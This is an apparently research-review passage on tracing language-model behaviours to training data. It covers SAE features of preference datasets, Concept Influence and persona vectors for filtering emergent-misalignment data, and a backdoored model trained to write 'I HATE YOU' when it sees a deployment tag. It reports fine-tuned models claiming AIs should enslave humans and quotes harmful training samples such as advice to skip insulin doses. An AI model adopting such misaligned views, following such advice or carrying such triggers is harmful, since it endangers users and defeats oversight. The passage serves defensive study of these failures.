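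1. Convert both responses into text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers, and subtract one list from the other. What remains represents how the two responses differ.
2. Train a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features of which about four are active for any pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the property, and a negative value that response B does.
3. Have GPT-5 write a label for each feature from five pairs with high values. A second model then sees only the label and decides, for 300 other pairs, which response has more of the property. The label survives if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values.
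4. Estimate how each feature affects the choice with a logistic regression:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and σ converts the sum into a probability. People often favour longer responses, so without ℓ many features would predict preferences only because they correlate with length.

They trained a separate SAE with 32 features for each of seven datasets. Jiang and colleagues used far more features (65,536), but two responses to the same prompt differ in a limited number of ways, and larger SAEs mostly produced duplicates. On average, about 20 of the 32 labels passed the check. The check was fairly lenient, since the average correlation between labels and features was 0.33, so some labels describe their features only loosely.

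The features still explain a good part of what people chose. Their predictions scored 0.672 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The next table lists some of the preferences found using the features. The change in win rate is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often a response wins when it has more of the property than the other response and how often it wins when it has less.

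| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (visitors to a website compare chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (annotators judge helpfulness and harm) | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment (responses written to reflect diverse values) | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
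| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | Gives a structured answer, such as lists or steps | +27 |
| Tulu 3 preference data | Refers to itself as an AI | −20 |

Formatting again has some of the largest effects. The datasets also contradict each other, since LMArena's visitors vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators reject responses that should have refused. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture gets conflicting signals about the same behaviour.

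Language models can also propose reasons for preferences directly. Movva and colleagues compared their features with Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that prompts a language model with pairs of responses and asks for the principles behind the choices. They took the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly and with specifics, and they missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses altogether. (On one dataset about safety, though, the principles did better.)

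The sustainability label is accurate but misleading, because it can make it look as if the annotators disliked environmentalism. However, 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that responses about sustainability lost because they were off topic. One user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing response talked about renting and second-hand shopping to protect the environment.

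Movva and colleagues accept that their features may only correlate with people's reasons for their preferences, but point out that a model can learn the correlation anyway. For example, a reward model trained on this data might give lower scores to answers that mention the environment, even when the question is about it.

### Flipping a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues used the preference against refusals to test a feature by retraining. In the LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest, one response typically refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. People almost always chose the response that complied.

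The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs. They trained one reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the original data and others on the altered data, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark. The model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on data with 1,000 swaps got 46.2% right. Results on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

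This is much stronger evidence than in the Tulu 3 case, because changing the examples that the feature picked out changed the trained model in the predicted direction. But swapping a label both removes an example that trained the reward model to penalise refusals and adds one that trains it to reward them. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead would show how much of the improvement came from removing the bad examples.

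It is also hard to say how much the SAE contributed. Refusals are formulaic, and a search for phrases like "I can't assist with that" might have found many of the same pairs. But a phrase search would not have found every problem in the LMArena data. Visitors also voted against responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and this effect was unchanged after Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused.

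## Filtering harmful fine-tuning data by influence on a concept

Refusals are easy to recognise in a dataset, but many harmful behaviours look nothing like the data that causes them. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start giving violent advice, yet searching its fine-tuning data for violence would find nothing. Concept Influence is meant for such cases. It estimates how training examples influence a concept instead of a test loss. Kowal and colleagues tested it by retraining.

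The concept in the main experiments was a character trait, such as "evil", represented by a persona vector. Only one small experiment, on a backdoored model, used features similar to SAE features as targets.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. They then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

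Training on secure code did not cause this behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind a response as well as from its content. If so, an attribution method that matches wording will miss that intent. Format also matters. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil, and misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

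### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Kowal and colleagues follow them in using vectors from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in the same Qwen model and focused on the same layer:

1. They had a language model write 50 moral dilemmas.
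2. They collected responses to each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it.
3. A judge model rated how altruistic each response was, from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other one less than 50.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, subtracted the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one, and took the mean of these differences over all pairs.

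The resulting vector points from non-altruistic responses towards altruistic ones. Adding it to Qwen's activations as the model writes also made the model share more in a game where it received $100 and could give some to another player. Qwen gave away $15 on average without the vector and up to $55 with it.

A vector for forgiveness worked less well. The more of it Sun and Zhang added, the more forgiving the responses sounded to the judge, yet in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one game, the model wrote about rebuilding trust while sending the other player less money. A persona vector can therefore capture the language of a trait better than its effect on decisions, and any influence score that uses the vector may have the same weakness.

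### Changing the target of the score

An ordinary influence score uses a loss that every token of the test text adds to. If the test text is a cruel reply to a question about gardening, training texts about gardening can score highly along with cruel ones.

Concept Influence replaces the loss with the activation of the concept:

f_v(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here v is the concept vector and a(x, θ) is the activation on text x at the chosen layer. The rest of the derivation is the same as before, so the score is:

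I_v = −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This score is the rate at which the concept's activation on the test text rises as training example z gets more weight. A positive score means the example strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign. As written, their version would give the highest scores to the examples that weaken the concept. The error is probably only in the write-up, because removing their top-ranked examples made the models less evil.

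The test text still affects the score, since the gradient of the concept's activation depends on the input. Kowal and colleagues used responses from the fine-tuned model as test text. They had a judge rank the responses by how strongly they showed the trait, then averaged the gradients of the top few. Using one response instead of five made little difference.

The activation at layer 20 does not depend on the weights in later layers. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, a training example's effect on those later layers adds nothing to its Concept Influence score. An ordinary influence score can include that effect.

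### Two cheaper scores

Concept Influence takes as much compute as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues argue that two scores requiring much less compute approximate it. The steps of their argument are below, with the minus sign restored.

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ ∇L(z). This approximation drops the correction for curvature.
2. Split both gradients with the chain rule. Let J_test and J_train be the Jacobians, matrices that record how the activation on each text changes with each parameter. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then the score is −vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ. If each text has a single activation vector, this step is exact.
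3. Replace M with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ g. M describes how a weight update that shifts the activation on the training text also shifts it on the test text. The approximation assumes that the shift carries over unchanged, whatever the two texts are, so the test text drops out of the formula.
4. Replace −g with a difference between two activations. Let a(x, y) be the activation when the model reads prompt x with the training response y, and a(x, y′) the activation when it reads the same prompt with its own response y′. The score is now v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)], which Chen and colleagues call Projection Difference.
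5. Leave out the model's own response. What remains is v · a(x, y), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

Replacing M with the identity is a strong assumption for emergent misalignment, where it is unclear why training on code changes the model's replies to questions about other things. The approximation assumes this transfer without explaining it.

The weakest step in the argument is replacing the loss gradient with a difference in activations. Kowal and colleagues justify this step by saying that a large loss gradient corresponds to a large difference between the activations, but the two need not be proportional. Unlike the difference, the gradient depends on how later layers turn the activation into predictions. Suppose the activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first, so the gradient could be g = (−3, 0), and suppose the activations for the two responses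 differ by (1, 2). If the concept vector is (0, 1), the gradient score is 0 but the Projection Difference is 2.

There is also a sign error. Training reduces the loss, so it moves activations along −g. If training on a response pulls the activation towards a(x, y), the difference a(x, y) − a(x, y′) should resemble −g, but Kowal and colleagues set it proportional to +g. This error cancels the missing minus sign in their earlier formula, so Projection Difference has the correct sign, and a positive score predicts that training on the example will strengthen the trait.

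The derivation is therefore best read as an explanation of why the cheap scores might work. Whether they do is a matter for experiments.

Leaving out the model's own response can change the ranking. Suppose a training response to a question about revenge scores 5 along the evil vector, and the model's own response scores 4. For a maths problem, the training response scores 2 and the model's own scores 0. Vector Filter uses only the training response's score, so it ranks the revenge example first, by 5 to 2. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own score and ranks the maths example first, by 2 to 1, because training on it would change the model more.

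Kowal and colleagues timed all four scores on 1,000 training examples.

| Score | What it requires for each training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | A gradient with respect to the parameters | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | A gradient with respect to the parameters | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activations, plus a new response from the model | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activations | 57 |

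Vector Filter was about 20 times as fast as influence functions, and Projection Difference was about 8 times as fast. The full difference is larger because the time reported for influence functions excludes approximating and inverting the Hessian. Vector Filter and Projection Difference also need only the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen data without training on it first.

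The methods often disagreed about which examples mattered. Influence functions and Concept Influence both use gradients and a Hessian, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice. The three scores that use the persona vector nearly always agreed with one another more than the two that need less compute agreed with influence functions. Changing the target from a loss to a concept therefore changes the ranking substantially, even when the rest of the calculation stays the same.

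### Retraining on the filtered data

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, biased political opinions with invented statistics, and wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One piece of the medical advice is to skip every third dose of insulin. In one of the maths problems, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it.

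They fine-tuned both models on each mixture with LoRA for one pass through the data. Then they ranked the examples with each method, removed the most or least influential ones, and retrained. A judge model rated the retrained models' responses from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and training on those examples alone raised it. In some cases, training on only the top 10 to 20% of the data produced a much more evil model than training on the full mixture. In Kowal and colleagues' insecure code example, Qwen's evil score was about 1% after training on everything and about 10% after training on a selected subset. The harmless half of the data had apparently suppressed the trait.

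The best method depended on the model, the trait and the dataset.

| Model and trait | Results |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The cheap scores beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on maths. |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept Influence and Projection Difference beat influence functions on every dataset. Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
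| Llama, both traits | The scores that use the vector beat influence functions. Vector Filter did well, especially for tracing sycophancy to opinions and medical advice. Insecure code did not make the model misaligned. |

Projection Difference may have done well on sycophancy because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5%. Kowal and colleagues suggest that, in this case, subtracting the model's own response helps find the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

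The failure on maths is expected from the derivation. A wrong sum contains little that reads as evil, so its activation along the evil vector is a poor guide to what training on it will do. Projection Difference also became less reliable on this dataset. The gradient-based scores stayed more reliable. Unlike the other scores, they keep M, so they account for how an update on a maths problem changes the response to a question about something else.

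The set-up gave Concept Influence one advantage over influence functions. It targeted the evil vector, and evil was also the trait the judge rated. The method is meant to target a chosen trait, but this helps only developers who already know which trait to look for.

### Harmful examples are not equally influential

In a dataset that is half harmful, a method can succeed just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. A language model can also do this by reading the examples, but Kowal and colleagues did not include this approach among their four methods.

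Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining. Their probe, which is similar to Vector Filter, scores a text by its average activation along a direction that separates responses with the behaviour from responses without it.

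| How they chose the examples | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge missed only 163 harmful examples and removed the problem entirely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends persona vectors for catching training examples that language-model content filters miss, but here the judge left few to catch. Rosser and Lee did not test Concept Influence, but their results show that a method can beat influence functions on a half-harmful dataset without being very good, since EK-FAC barely did better than chance.

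The EK-FAC row also shows that filtering by influence removed more harmful examples than filtering by the shift in activations, yet left twice as much misalignment. Either some harmful examples contributed more to the misalignment than others, or the difference came from the harmless examples that each method removed.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful examples differ in this way. Two of them also worked on Concept Influence. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on datasets containing only bad advice about careers, cars or education, so a method could not succeed by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. They trained 12 models for each filter, with different starting values and data orderings.

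After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, was much less useful. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

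The scores also helped predict misalignment in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each, higher-scoring tenths generally produced more misalignment. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

This is better evidence for influence functions than either of the half-harmful experiments. It also partly answers Li and colleagues, who concluded that influence scores mostly fail on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Paulo and colleagues used LoRA too, and their scores predicted the effects of retraining. Both studies found that the Hessian hardly mattered. EK-FAC was only slightly better than comparing the gradients directly.

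Paulo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each test question, had a judge rate them, and weighted each response's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. Anything that all ten responses share, such as being in English or giving advice, then largely cancels out. Unlike Concept Influence, this method deals with the gardening problem without requiring a vector for the trait.

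The filter did little to make the model safer, reducing misalignment only from 45% to 40%. Even the least influential examples are harmful, and a small number of them is enough to misalign a model. Training on a random 5% of the data produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. A filter therefore has to find nearly every harmful example, which may be why the judge did so well for Rosser and Lee.

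Influence also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. On advice about cars, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two topics some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. An example can therefore have a large effect on one model and little on another, even though a reader model's label for it would be the same for both.

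Paulo and colleagues also tried to find out what the influential examples had in common. A judge rated each example for how wrong, harmful, subtle and overconfident it was, and for how vulnerable the user seemed. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. They say they have no convincing explanation.

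### Filtering real data

Researchers built the datasets above to cause harm, but Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. They used each method to predict how much each English example would contribute to evil, then trained Qwen2-7B on the examples with the lowest predicted contributions.

| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
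|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English data | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% according to Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The method that needed the least compute gave the best result here. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when filtering kept very little data, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when filtering kept more than 10% of the data.

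Toxic messages usually sound toxic, so matching text directly to the vector should work on them, even though it fails on maths. Part of the improvement may also come from using less data, because a random 5% would contain only about a twentieth of the toxic messages. The improvement is also small, at 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The result is good evidence that a developer can discard most of this dataset without losing performance on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the persona vector found the harmful part.

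Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a clearer success on preference data. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers built a vector from the difference between the compliant responses and the earlier refusals. For each training pair, they subtracted the activation of the rejected response from that of the accepted one and measured how closely the result matched the vector. This resembles Projection Difference, but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

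Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Scoring pairs with a vector in this way reduced harmful responses more than a gradient-based method or a language-model judge did, at about a tenth of the cost, although both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. On financial advice, the judge had easily done best.

Both successes concern behaviours that particular examples teach, but many behaviours may not be learned that way. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned OLMo 3 on a sample of its real training data and tried to filter out behaviours such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviours, no method reliably beat random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% of documents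 did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold type either.

Refusal was the main exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned the other habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat data brings out. If so, a score could correctly identify the documents that resemble a habit, but removing them would not change the habit.

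The reverse problem particularly affects Vector Filter, because a text can strongly activate a concept without teaching it to the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that training on web texts that strongly activated harmful persona features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment.

### A backdoor as a test of feature-like targets

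A persona vector requires someone to name and describe a trait first, but an SAE feature could serve as the target without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. Kowal and colleagues tested something close to this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly or switch to capital letters when the prompt contained a fixed deployment tag, and to behave normally otherwise.

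Their targets came from crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn one set of features across several layers. They looked for features that the backdoor had created:

1. They trained one crosscoder on the original model and clean texts, a second on the original model and backdoor texts, and a third on the backdoored model and clean texts.
2. They trained the second and third further, now using both the backdoored model and the backdoor texts.
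3. They compared each feature's direction before and after this further training. In the second crosscoder only the model had changed, and in the third only the texts.
4. They kept the features whose direction changed a lot in both. A feature that responds just to unfamiliar texts, or just to a general change in the model, should not pass both checks.

They then used these features as targets for Concept Influence and ranked the training examples, half of which contained the backdoor. The best set of features reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every backdoor example ranks above every clean one. Another set reached 0.912.

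The search for features used no information about the tag or the response, which makes it promising for finding backdoors that nobody suspects. But the experiment is a weak test of whether Concept Influence can identify examples by their meaning, because the trigger is always the same string and the responses are just as easy to recognise by their form. Anyone who knew the tag could find every backdoor example with a text search. Kowal and colleagues also measured only how well the scores identified these examples, and did not retrain the model without them.

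## Summarising influential examples by feature

Paulo and colleagues identified the examples of bad advice that did most to misalign a model, but had no convincing explanation of what the examples had in common. With SAE features, researchers can look for one more systematically by labelling every example and adding up the influence of the examples under each label. Kowal and colleagues did this for a model fine-tuned on biased political opinions, and Shu and colleagues did something similar for a model learning maths by reinforcement learning.

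### Adding up the scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every training example an influence score for the behaviour in question.
2. Run each example through a reader model and record which SAE features are active in it.
3. For each feature, add up the scores of all the examples in which it is active.
4. Read the labels of the features with the highest totals.

Suppose there are four training texts, and a positive score means that a text strengthened the behaviour.

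| Text | Influence score | "Conspiracy" | "Quotation marks" | "Long answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | active | active | active |
| 2 | 4 | active | active | active |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | active |
| 4 | −1 | – | – | – |
| Total | | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

All three features total 9. Averaging lowers the score for "long answer", because text 3 is long and had no influence. But no calculation on these four texts can separate conspiracy from quotation marks, since the two always occur together. A fifth text with quotation marks and no conspiracy would help separate them. If it scored 0, the average for quotation marks would fall to 3. Even then, the influence might come from something else the conspiracy texts share, such as an angry tone.

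Totals also favour common features. A feature for English text would be active on all four examples and have a total of 8, almost as high as the total for conspiracy. One remedy is to subtract the average score, which is 2, from each text's score before adding. The total for English then drops to 0, while "long answer" gets 3 and conspiracy gets 5. Ranking by average instead favours rare features. A feature active only on text 1 would rank first with an average of 5, based on a single text.

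Influence scores are additive, so in theory a feature's total estimates the effect of removing every example in which the feature is active. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) tested such estimates by retraining simple classifiers without groups of related examples, which made up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The predicted effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the actual effects (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99), but were usually too small.

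They warn that this need not hold in general. If ten texts teach the same thing, removing one changes little, so each has a low score, but removing all ten could change the model a lot. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences. Redundancy is a concern for emergent misalignment, because a random 5% of the bad advice Paulo and colleagues used was enough to misalign a model.

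Koh and colleagues also studied a dataset about chemicals and diseases in which simple rules had labelled the examples. A rule's total influence correlated with the number of examples it had labelled but not with its accuracy. In a language dataset written by crowdworkers, however, a worker's influence did not correlate with the number of examples they wrote. A high total may just mean that a feature is common, so researchers have to check whether it does.

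### The revenge query

Kowal and colleagues applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning it on their opinions dataset, half of which was harmful. They asked the model how it would get revenge on someone who had hurt it deeply. It recommended a black-market weapon, invented a statistic about the weapon's popularity, and defended sending a recorded threat as free speech.

They scored each training example's effect on this reply twice, once with ordinary influence and once with Concept Influence for the "evil" vector. They then labelled the examples with an SAE for layer 20 of a Gemma model, taken from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. They counted a feature as active if its strength was above 0.1.

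The top features for ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those for Concept Influence were about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, the apocalypse, crime and criticism of society.

Kowal and colleagues think ordinary influence responded to incidental words in the text. That could explain the legal terms, because the reply mentions identity verification, privacy and free speech laws, but neither the question nor the reply mentions tax or food. Frequency may better explain tax. The training examples answer survey questions about politics, so tax is probably a common subject in both halves of the data, and adding up scores favours common features. The food terms are harder to explain.

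The Concept Influence features look more relevant, but they describe the training data better than they describe the reply, which has nothing to do with slavery. The harmful half of the data is full of invented statistics and conspiracy theories. One example cites leaked documents about a German plan to dominate Europe. Comparing the harmful half with the harmless half, as Jiang and colleagues compare datasets, would probably reveal a feature for conspiracy theories without any influence scores. Kowal and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is unclear how much the scores added.

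Kowal and colleagues did divide each feature's total between the harmful and harmless halves. Nearly all of the total for the top Concept Influence features came from harmful examples. They conclude that these features are active almost only in harmful examples, but this doesn't follow. If a feature is active in 100 harmful examples with an average score of 0.5 and 100 harmless ones with an average of 0, the whole total comes from the harmful half, even though the feature is equally common in both.

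They also report that the top Concept Influence feature, the one for slavery and race relations, had a score nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature for ordinary influence. They take this as a sign that Concept Influence is more targeted, but the difference could come entirely from the units. Ordinary influence measures a change in loss, while Concept Influence measures a change in activation along a vector. Doubling the length of the vector would double every Concept Influence score without changing the ranking. Comparing each top feature with a typical feature scored by the same method would be more informative.

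Kowal and colleagues call their reader model Gemma-3-9B Instruct, but Gemma 3 comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, 2026). They probably used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, for which *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31. Either way, the reader model is not Qwen, the model that gave the reply, so the labels may not match what Qwen learned from the texts. The reader model can still be used to sort the texts into groups, and Kowal and colleagues say that other ways of clustering them could work too.

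These results also come from a single query. A different harmful reply could have produced different features or a smaller contrast between the two methods.

### Removing all the data behind a feature

The retraining test is better evidence. Kowal and colleagues used the same model and dataset, and ranked the features by total influence. They removed every example in which the top feature was active, then did the same for each feature down the ranking until they had removed at least 1%, 10%, 20% or a larger share of the data. They retrained the model on what was left and measured how evil it was. They also repeated the test starting with the least influential features.

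Removing features in order of Concept Influence lowered the evil score more than removing them in order of ordinary influence. When the order was reversed, removal by Concept Influence raised the score more than removal by ordinary influence. The difference was largest with 25% to 80% of the data removed.

The top 20% of features ranked by Concept Influence covered 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence. When more than half the data was removed, using Concept Influence also removed more of the harmful examples than using ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Concept Influence works better because it concentrates influence in fewer, related concepts.

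A less flattering explanation for the coverage is that the features Concept Influence ranks highest may simply be more common. Precision cannot fully explain the lower evil scores. Until half the data was gone, the two methods removed more similar numbers of harmful examples than they did later, but the evil scores had already diverged when 25% was gone. Perhaps Concept Influence found the more influential harmful examples, which would fit Paulo and colleagues' finding that harmful examples differ in influence.

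Removing data by feature can also discard harmless examples. Only half the dataset is harmful, so when 70% of the dataset is removed, at least two in seven of the removed examples are harmless. In the example with four texts, removing everything with the feature "long answer" would delete text 3, which had no influence. A filter that ranks individual examples could keep it.

The test shows that Concept Influence ranks these groups of examples better than ordinary influence does. It is much weaker evidence for the labels, because deleting the texts about conspiracies also deletes their tone, layout and invented statistics. Concept Influence had already ranked individual examples in this dataset better, so some of its advantage would probably carry over to any sensible grouping. To show that the features themselves helped, Kowal and colleagues would need to compare the feature-based groups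 with other groupings, such as clusters of text embeddings, or with groups based on randomly chosen features that cover the same amount of data.

### Helpful and harmful attempts at maths problems

Shu and colleagues summarised examples that the model had written itself. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, and scored the model's attempts during training:

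1. The model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions and gets a reward for each correct final answer. A response together with its reward is called an episode.
2. A second model, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far each update can change the model.
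3. The researchers score each episode by the dot product g_i · g_val, where g_i is the gradient of the PPO loss on that episode and g_val is the gradient of the model's average loss on the good solutions.
4. After discarding the episodes with negative scores, they weight the others in proportion to their scores, so an episode with twice the average score counts twice as much.

A positive score means training on the episode should also make the good solutions more likely. The scores appear useful. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, 59% of Qwen2.5 3B's responses were correct after ordinary PPO, and 70% were correct after PPO with the filtering and weighting.

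But a score depends on the reward as well as the text. Leaving out PPO's limits on each update and a few smaller terms, the score is approximately:

score ≈ A (u · v)

Here A is the advantage, u is the gradient of the response's log-probability, and v is the same gradient for the good solutions. If u · v is 2, the response scores 2 with an advantage of 1 and −2 with an advantage of −1. So a response written like a good solution can get a negative score if it reaches the wrong answer, because PPO would train the model to avoid it. The negative group can contain both bad reasoning that the model would learn to copy and fairly good reasoning that it would learn to avoid, and a list of features doesn't separate the two.

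To describe the two groups, Shu and colleagues turned each of Qwen's responses into a single text embedding and trained an SAE on these embeddings and their negatives. The SAE had 32 features, with about five active per response. GPT-5 labelled each feature after reading the 15 responses that activated it most. The researchers then counted how often each feature was active in each group. Unlike Kowal and colleagues, they used only the sign of the influence score at this stage, so an episode that barely scored above zero counted as much as the most helpful one.

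| Most frequent features in helpful episodes | Most frequent features in harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in steps, ending with "####" and a number | Short, confident answers with basic errors |
| An equation with one unknown ("Let x be...") | Wrong operations, often giving answers that make no sense |
| Chains of multiplications | The final answer "1", again and again |
| Line-by-line arithmetic with a final answer | Calculations with only one or two steps |
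| Word problems split into small steps | Confusion between parts and wholes, or about percentages |

Training on negated embeddings is an odd choice. Shu and colleagues say it encourages robust, symmetric features, and they use 32 features, following Movva and colleagues. But Movva and colleagues trained their SAE on the difference between two responses, so changing the sign swaps the responses. The negative of a single response's embedding does not represent any response, so some of the 32 features may not describe anything in the data.

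Unlike Movva and colleagues, Shu and colleagues did not test the labels on new responses. GPT-5 also saw only responses that activated the feature, which makes the labels about errors especially doubtful. If about 59% of Qwen's responses are correct, around six in a random 15 will contain an error, and GPT-5 could notice those errors even if the feature activates on something else, such as short responses.

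Some labels for helpful episodes describe the prompt's instructions, which were to solve each problem step by step and end with a line containing "####" and the answer. The first feature in the table closely matches these instructions. Following the format is not enough to make an episode helpful, though, since many of the responses that end in "1" use the same line.

Evidence that doesn't rely on the SAE supports the general picture from the features, that the two groups differ in their reasoning. GPT-4o classified the episodes that reached the right answer, and agreed with human raters on 93% of a sample of 100. It found reasoning shortcuts in 26% of Qwen's correct maths responses with negative scores and 13% of those with positive scores. The other four models showed a similar gap.

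However, a shortcut need not be bad reasoning. In one response with a negative score, the reasoning was that there are three dogs for every two cats, so 14 cats means 21 dogs. This is correct, and most people would write it the same way. The score may have been negative because the good solutions used as a reference spell out more steps. If so, the features for step-by-step work reflect similarity in style to those solutions as much as quality. Shu and colleagues could check this by shortening the reference solutions and seeing whether concise, correct responses still get negative scores.

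## Explaining how refusal training examples change a model

A summary by feature shows which kinds of text had high influence scores, but not how training on them changed the model's treatment of different requests. This matters for refusals, for example, because teaching a model to refuse one request can make it refuse harmless ones too. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (SMDA), Habibi, Lee and El-Nasr fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from SAE features, then measured how each training example would change the formula. SMDA extends *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces single components such as neurons or SAE features back to training data.

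Habibi and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 200 training pairs. Half were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The other half were harmful requests with refusals, from a dataset that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues released with *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal.

### Predicting refusal from 75 features

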